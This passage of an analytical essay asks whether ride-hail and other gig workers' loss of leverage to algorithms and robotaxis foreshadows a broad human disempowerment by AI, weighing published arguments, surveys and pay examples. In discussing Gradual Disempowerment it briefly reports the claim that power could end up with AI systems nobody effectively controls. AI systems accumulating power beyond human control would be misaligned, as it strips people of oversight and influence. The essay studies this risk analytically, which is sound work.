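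The employers probably saved several times what they paid. Cargo grew so much during the 1960s that employers never had to pay the weekly guarantee, so the agreement was never tested under the conditions it was written for. It also protected fully registered workers first. Partly registered workers, known as B men, did not get the same guarantees, and the agreement did nothing for people who would have joined the docks later. Disputes over containers and job assignments contributed to a strike of more than four months in 1971 and 1972.

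Ride-hailing drivers have no work rules to give up, since Uber can already add robotaxis without asking them. They don't control who joins the workforce, and a strike over Waymo's expansion would send passengers to Waymo. Dockworkers bargained with the employers who would profit from the machines, but the company that gains most from replacing drivers is often not the one they work for. Even a strong drivers' union might therefore find that Uber had little to offer in exchange.

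Drivers do have some influence over whether governments allow robotaxis at all. In places such as New York and Boston, they could offer to drop their opposition in return for a fee on robotaxi rides, income support for long-serving drivers and priority for depot jobs. Waymo might accept, because a delay in a large city could cost it more than a fee of a dollar a ride. The state would have to collect the money and decide who qualifies. Drivers would have to negotiate before the permits are issued, because once a company carries hundreds of thousands of passengers a week, its customers will lobby to keep it.

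## Whether gig workers foreshadow a wider loss of power

Drivers' groups have helped keep robotaxis out of New York and Boston, even though their members have little say over what Uber pays them. Some writers on AI doubt that people could keep such political influence if machines did most of their work. Gig workers provide some evidence for the part of that argument about bargaining at work, but much weaker evidence about politics.

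### The general argument

Employers need workers, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. People have influence partly because they can refuse to do these things. If AI systems can do the same work, a refusal affects employers and governments less, just as a driver's refusal affects Uber less when it has a robotaxi nearby. The result could be disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to influence their economic and political conditions.

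*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they run on human work. Institutions that need workers have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative, whatever voters want. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence benefits people more than deliberate steering does, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

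Kulveit and colleagues' claim about labour mainly concerns income. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, that money stops going mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. The paper mentions only in passing that unions would lose leverage once employers could use AI instead, although this is the part of the argument that evidence from gig work can test.

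People could lose power even if no AI system seeks it, because firms and states adopt AI when their rivals do. People might even get richer while losing influence. For example, they might live comfortably on government payments but have no way to defend them if a later government cut them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give labour a more central role in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They describe labour as most people's ["main lever of power"]. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour would remove the financial reason. Drago and Laine expect power to pass to the companies that own AI and the governments that tax them, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could end up with AI systems that nobody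 effectively controls.

Drago and Laine's main evidence is the "resource curse", the tendency of governments in countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. But the countries they discuss treat their citizens very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is one of the best places in the world to live. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to the strong democracy it had before it found oil, and Oman's to rulers who feared revolt. They expect AI surveillance to make revolts much less threatening to rulers.

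This evidence suggests that a government that doesn't need its people's labour is dangerous mainly where institutions were already weak, which is a narrower claim than the name "curse" implies. Drago and Laine accept that an incentive doesn't make an outcome certain, though they think incentives usually determine it in the long run.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these theories, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. This assumption matters more for the predictions about states than for those about workplaces. Translators have already lost work to existing AI, and a pause in progress would not bring it back.

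### The step from gig workers to everyone

Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Drago and Laine build their case on gig workers. Anyone who treats these workers as an early sign of general disempowerment is making an inference, which needs roughly these premises:

1. Algorithms and AI weakened gig workers' leverage, over and above the effects of their legal status and of competition from other workers.
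2. AI will be able to do most other people's work cheaply enough to threaten them too.
3. Employers will manage other workers with similar software, or put them on similar terms.
4. New kinds of human work won't restore the leverage that people lose.
5. People who lose leverage at work will also lose political influence.

The inference fails if any of these is true only of gig workers.

### Whether gig workers were weak from the start

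Ride-hail drivers had little leverage even before robotaxis were available, because they were self-employed and almost anyone with a car could compete with them. Hand-loom weavers, whose trade was similarly crowded, lost most of their pay without any software managing them. In Britain, most of the fall in Uber drivers' hourly pay came from longer waits, which a surplus of drivers could have caused. A nurse with a licence, a contract and a union might reasonably conclude that these workers' experience doesn't apply to her.

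Nurses can become gig workers too. Work-Bites' *Senate Sleeps While 'Bossware' Continues to Surveil American Workers*, citing a report from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes apps that supply hospitals and nursing homes with temporary nurses and nursing assistants. On one app, ShiftKey, workers bid for shifts by naming the lowest wage they will take, without knowing what the hospital pays the app. Suppose a nursing assistant would accept $22 an hour and the hospital would pay $35. She has to guess how low her rivals will bid, and if she bids $22, she gets none of the $13 difference.

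Nursing apps show that an occupation can acquire gig conditions even if it requires a licence, but not that most protected occupations will. The apps still serve only part of the profession, and app-based work in the United States has grown mostly in driving and delivery. A hospital that finds agency staff unreliable may also go back to permanent contracts.

### Algorithmic management in ordinary jobs

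Other workers could also lose bargaining power while keeping their contracts, if their employers manage them as Uber manages drivers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), an American think tank, surveyed nearly 1,300 workers, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers in every EU country for *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025).

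| Place | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Managers | 90% said their firm had at least one of the 15 tools |
| **France, Germany, Italy and Spain** | Managers | 79% said so |
| **Japan** | Managers | 40% said so |
| **United States** | Workers | About a third said software managed their tasks or schedules |
| **European Union** | Workers | Software set schedules for 24% and tasks for 21% |

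The managers' figures are much higher because a firm counts even if it uses only one tool on a few people. The OECD also counts software that only collects data about workers. An electronic shift rota in a bakery would qualify. The workers' answers are a better guide to how many people software directs.

Ordinary employees also face much less intensive monitoring than gig workers. In a survey by Eurofound, an EU agency, and the European Labour Authority, three quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking and two thirds said that software monitored their communications. The Joint Research Centre reports that 37% of EU workers in general have their hours monitored automatically, and Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that 12% have their calls or emails monitored. The Joint Research Centre classes just 2% of EU workers as "fully platformised", meaning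 they experience all the main types of digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

Drivers lose the most leverage when software sets their pay, but there is less evidence that this practice is spreading. Dubal co-wrote *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, a 2025 audit of 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. It identified 20 whose products were at high risk of producing what Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination. Of these, five made products for customer service and four for health care, and 16 linked their products to payroll or personnel systems. The vendors' customers include large employers such as Colgate-Palmolive and the mortgage company Freddie Mac.

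The audit covers what the products can do, but doesn't measure how many people are paid through them or how much wages vary. A call centre might buy one to schedule shifts and never connect it to pay. Where software does affect employees' pay, it often works less visibly than Uber's offers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes edited timesheets, automatic deductions and rules about who qualifies for a payment. If a payroll program deducts a half-hour lunch from an eight-hour shift that a worker spent entirely on the ward, she loses about 6% of her pay, but she still has an hourly rate that her union can negotiate.

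Employers are increasingly using management software, but mostly to schedule and monitor people. If they begin to vary employees' base pay according to what each will accept, the comparison with gig drivers will become much stronger.

### Whether other work is as easy to replace

A taxi ride is an unusually uniform task. It has a start, a destination and a price, and everyone can tell whether the passenger arrived. A head teacher's work has no outcome that is so easy to check, and a company would struggle even to specify what a replacement should do.

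Freelance work is the best evidence against the objection that gig work is too uniform to foreshadow what happens in other jobs. Translation, writing and web design vary far more than taxi rides, yet demand for freelancers in all three has fallen. But freelance jobs are often single tasks, whereas an in-house translator may also advise colleagues, check contracts and remember what the company promised a customer last year.

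Employers can also measure more of what workers do than they used to. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's audit found vendors that turn customer satisfaction into scores and apply the same performance targets to very different roles. A poor score can cost a worker a bonus even if the score is a bad measure of her work, so it can weaken her position in a pay dispute long before a machine can do her job.

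Robotaxis also spread much more slowly than language models, so the pace of drivers' displacement is a poor guide to how fast AI will displace other workers, and office workers could lose their jobs sooner.

Drago and Laine expect AI to replace junior office workers first, in a process they call "pyramid replacement". They imagine an AI system that does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Most firms would first hire fewer juniors and keep their existing staff, then lay people off when a recession or a bad quarter gave them a reason. More capable systems would later replace middle managers, and robots would take over manual work last. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, cautious managers and union pressure could slow the process.

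If firms start by hiring fewer people, experienced staff could keep their jobs for years, as established drivers could if fewer newcomers signed up. The staff's bargaining power might still fall, because an analyst who threatened to resign would have few other firms to go to. For people who work on computers, freelance writers and translators are therefore a better early test than drivers.

### Whether AI could make people's work more valuable

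Machines have often raised demand for the people who do the remaining tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson point to the new tasks that appeared in the second half of the nineteenth century. An accountant who can finish twice as many audits with AI may be worth more to her firm, and if other firms also want to hire her, she gains bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks, so people could move to more complex ones, but AI may learn those too. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed period. In the model, wages rise at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. The accountant's pay would follow this path if software first helped her with audits and later did them alone. Rising pay in the next few years would therefore fit both the optimistic and the pessimistic view.

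People may also prefer humans for some jobs, such as teaching young children. Drago and Laine accept this but argue that governments would have no incentive to fund schools once they no longer needed educated workers. But parents would still vote, and those with money could pay teachers themselves. Drago and Laine's reply works only if parents have already lost both their income and their political influence, so it isn't evidence that this loss will happen.

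Even those who take the pessimistic view seriously are unsure about the timing. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the researcher Matthew Barnett, who sees a roughly one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045. His estimate is a personal guess, and gig workers' experience can do little to confirm it, because so far they have mostly been able to look for work that AI doesn't do.

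### Whether voters keep power that workers lose

People who lose bargaining power with their employer can still vote. In September 2026 California's governor signed four laws on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One bars employers from disciplining or firing anyone solely on the basis of an automated system. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must check the decision against other information. Another law requires employers to disclose in mass layoff notices when AI has wholly or substantially caused the job losses. The state's union federation sponsored both laws, which passed despite opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce.

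A similar effort failed in Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis vetoed a bill that would have stopped companies from using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages (Colorado Sun, 2026). The bill would have prevented Uber and Lyft from using such data to pay drivers differently, according to the Miami Herald. This veto was Polis's second in a year against limits on price-setting algorithms. Companies can also win over voters, as gig companies did with California's Proposition 22 in 2020.

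The defeats fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument that companies can turn economic power into political power, which then brings them more economic power. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that redistribution would solve the problem. If people lived on payments funded by taxes on AI companies, they would depend more on a government that needed them less, and officials would have much less reason to fear a general strike.

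American states such as California and Colorado still depend on human labour, so we can't yet tell from their laws whether workers could keep power through votes alone. The record so far suggests that workers can keep political influence after losing influence at work. Drivers have found it easier to win support from city councils than concessions from Uber, whereas weavers in the 1820s had neither kind of influence.

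Unions are a weak point in this defence. The California laws depended on an organisation funded by workers' dues. If AI reduced union membership, workers would still have their votes but could lose the lobbyists and lawyers who turn votes into laws.

### Three thought experiments

In ride-hailing, drivers' legal status, the competition among them and the software that manages them all arrived together. Imagining a change in one of these while the others stay the same helps to separate their effects.

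If Uber had to employ its drivers with full employee rights but kept the same algorithms, it would have to pay them while they waited, so it would stop adding drivers whenever there were too few passengers. Longer waits after Uber's 2023 pricing change cost British drivers about £2.50 an hour, and Uber would have borne most of that cost if it had employed them. Drivers might still struggle to contest a rating or find out why the app sent them fewer trips.

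The nearest real case is the 2% of EU workers who are fully platformised, most of whom are presumably employees. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found that these workers generally have worse conditions, while some milder forms of algorithmic management make no significant difference. Employee rights therefore don't seem to prevent all the harm, though employers may use the most software in jobs that were already unpleasant. A Finnish study summarised by FEPS, a centre-left European think tank, concluded that the software need not weaken employees if they know how their employer uses it. But fewer than half of the study's survey respondents were happy with what their employer told them or thought they had a say in how it used the software.

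**Robotaxis in a unionised taxi trade.** Suppose a city limits the number of taxis and a strong union wins drivers three quarters of the gain from each trip. In the earlier example, where a trip is worth $20 and the driver's outside option is $8, these drivers would earn $17, compared with $11 for drivers who get a quarter of the gain.

| Driver's pay per trip | Before robotaxis | With a $14 robotaxi | Loss |
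|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong union, three-quarter share** | $17.00 | $12.50 | $4.50 |
| **No union, quarter share** | $11.00 | $9.50 | $1.50 |

The unionised drivers lose three times as much, although they still earn more. So if gig workers were always weak, as the objection holds, they had little to lose, and their experience may understate what AI could do to the pay of workers with more leverage, such as doctors or airline pilots.

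A union might also stop the robotaxis or demand payment for accepting them. The closest real precedent for such a union is the Pacific dockworkers, who demanded payment for accepting new machinery, but their employers needed them, while Waymo needs no drivers. Wuhan's taxi drivers faced robotaxis but had no independent union to bargain for them.

**Self-employed drivers with a published rate.** In the final case, drivers remain self-employed and anyone can join, but the platform publishes what it pays per mile and minute. London's Uber drivers came closest to this before 2023, when Uber charged by time and distance and took a fixed share. Khurram, one of the drivers Sharp interviewed, remembers that arrangement as predictable. Mehmet now gets offers of £6 or £7 for journeys that could once have earned him £15. He thinks Uber became more aggressive about pay after a Supreme Court ruling gave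 drivers some workers' rights in 2021, although Uber didn't change its pricing until 2023.

Those terms protected drivers' share of each fare but did little to limit competition from new drivers. American drivers also had published rates when Hall and colleagues found that higher fares barely raised hourly earnings. Competition from new drivers therefore probably explains more of drivers' low hourly pay than the algorithms do, though the algorithms better explain why platforms could take a larger share of expensive trips.

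### What would tell the two readings apart

If gig workers are a special case, AI should mostly reduce the bargaining power of workers who are self-employed or easy to replace. People with contracts, scarce qualifications and unions should start to lose bargaining power too if gig workers are an early case of a wider loss.

| Observation | Gig workers are a special case | Gig workers are an early case |
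|---|---|---|
| **Pay after an employer announces plans to automate** | Falls mainly for contractors and in crowded occupations | Also falls for well-protected employees, before the machines arrive |
| **Union contracts in newly exposed professions** | Raises keep pace with those in similar unexposed professions | Raises fall behind, or unions give up pay for job guarantees |
| **Pay-setting software in ordinary jobs** | Mostly affects schedules and bonuses | Base pay starts to differ between people doing the same job |

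The most direct test would be to track wages after an announcement, but there seems to be no good study of this yet. Arnoud's research on the threat of automation did not use dated announcements. California's new layoff notices could provide some dates. Among firms that lay people off, researchers could compare the remaining staff's later raises at those that blame AI and those that blame falling sales. Both groups would have lived through job cuts, so a difference between them would be easier to attribute to AI. The notices won't cover firms that automate without mass layoffs, and some employers may avoid mentioning AI.

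A rise in pay would not settle the question either. Because young people stayed out of the trade, the teamsters' wages rose before motor trucks replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues predict a similar pattern, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which employers and students stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to make worthless, even while people still do all the work. If nursing pay rose while applications to nursing schools collapsed, the rise could be a sign of trouble. Studies of wages therefore also need to track recruitment and training.

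Union contracts would allow a closer comparison, because one employer often bargains with several groups of workers at once. A hospital might employ medical coders, who turn doctors' notes into billing codes, and porters, whose work AI can't yet do. If the coders' raises fell behind the porters' as AI improved, but the hospital still employed as many coders, the threat of replacement would be a likely explanation. Researchers would also have to count anything the coders got instead of larger raises, such as a promise of no layoffs.

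Signs of political disempowerment would probably come later. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money, and expect the curse to be taking hold when the mix of revenue looks more like an oil state's. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Norway would already fit the oil-state pattern, so the revenue mix isn't enough on its own. A more telling sign would be governments cutting schools and benefits against voters' wishes as they came to rely less on taxing wages.
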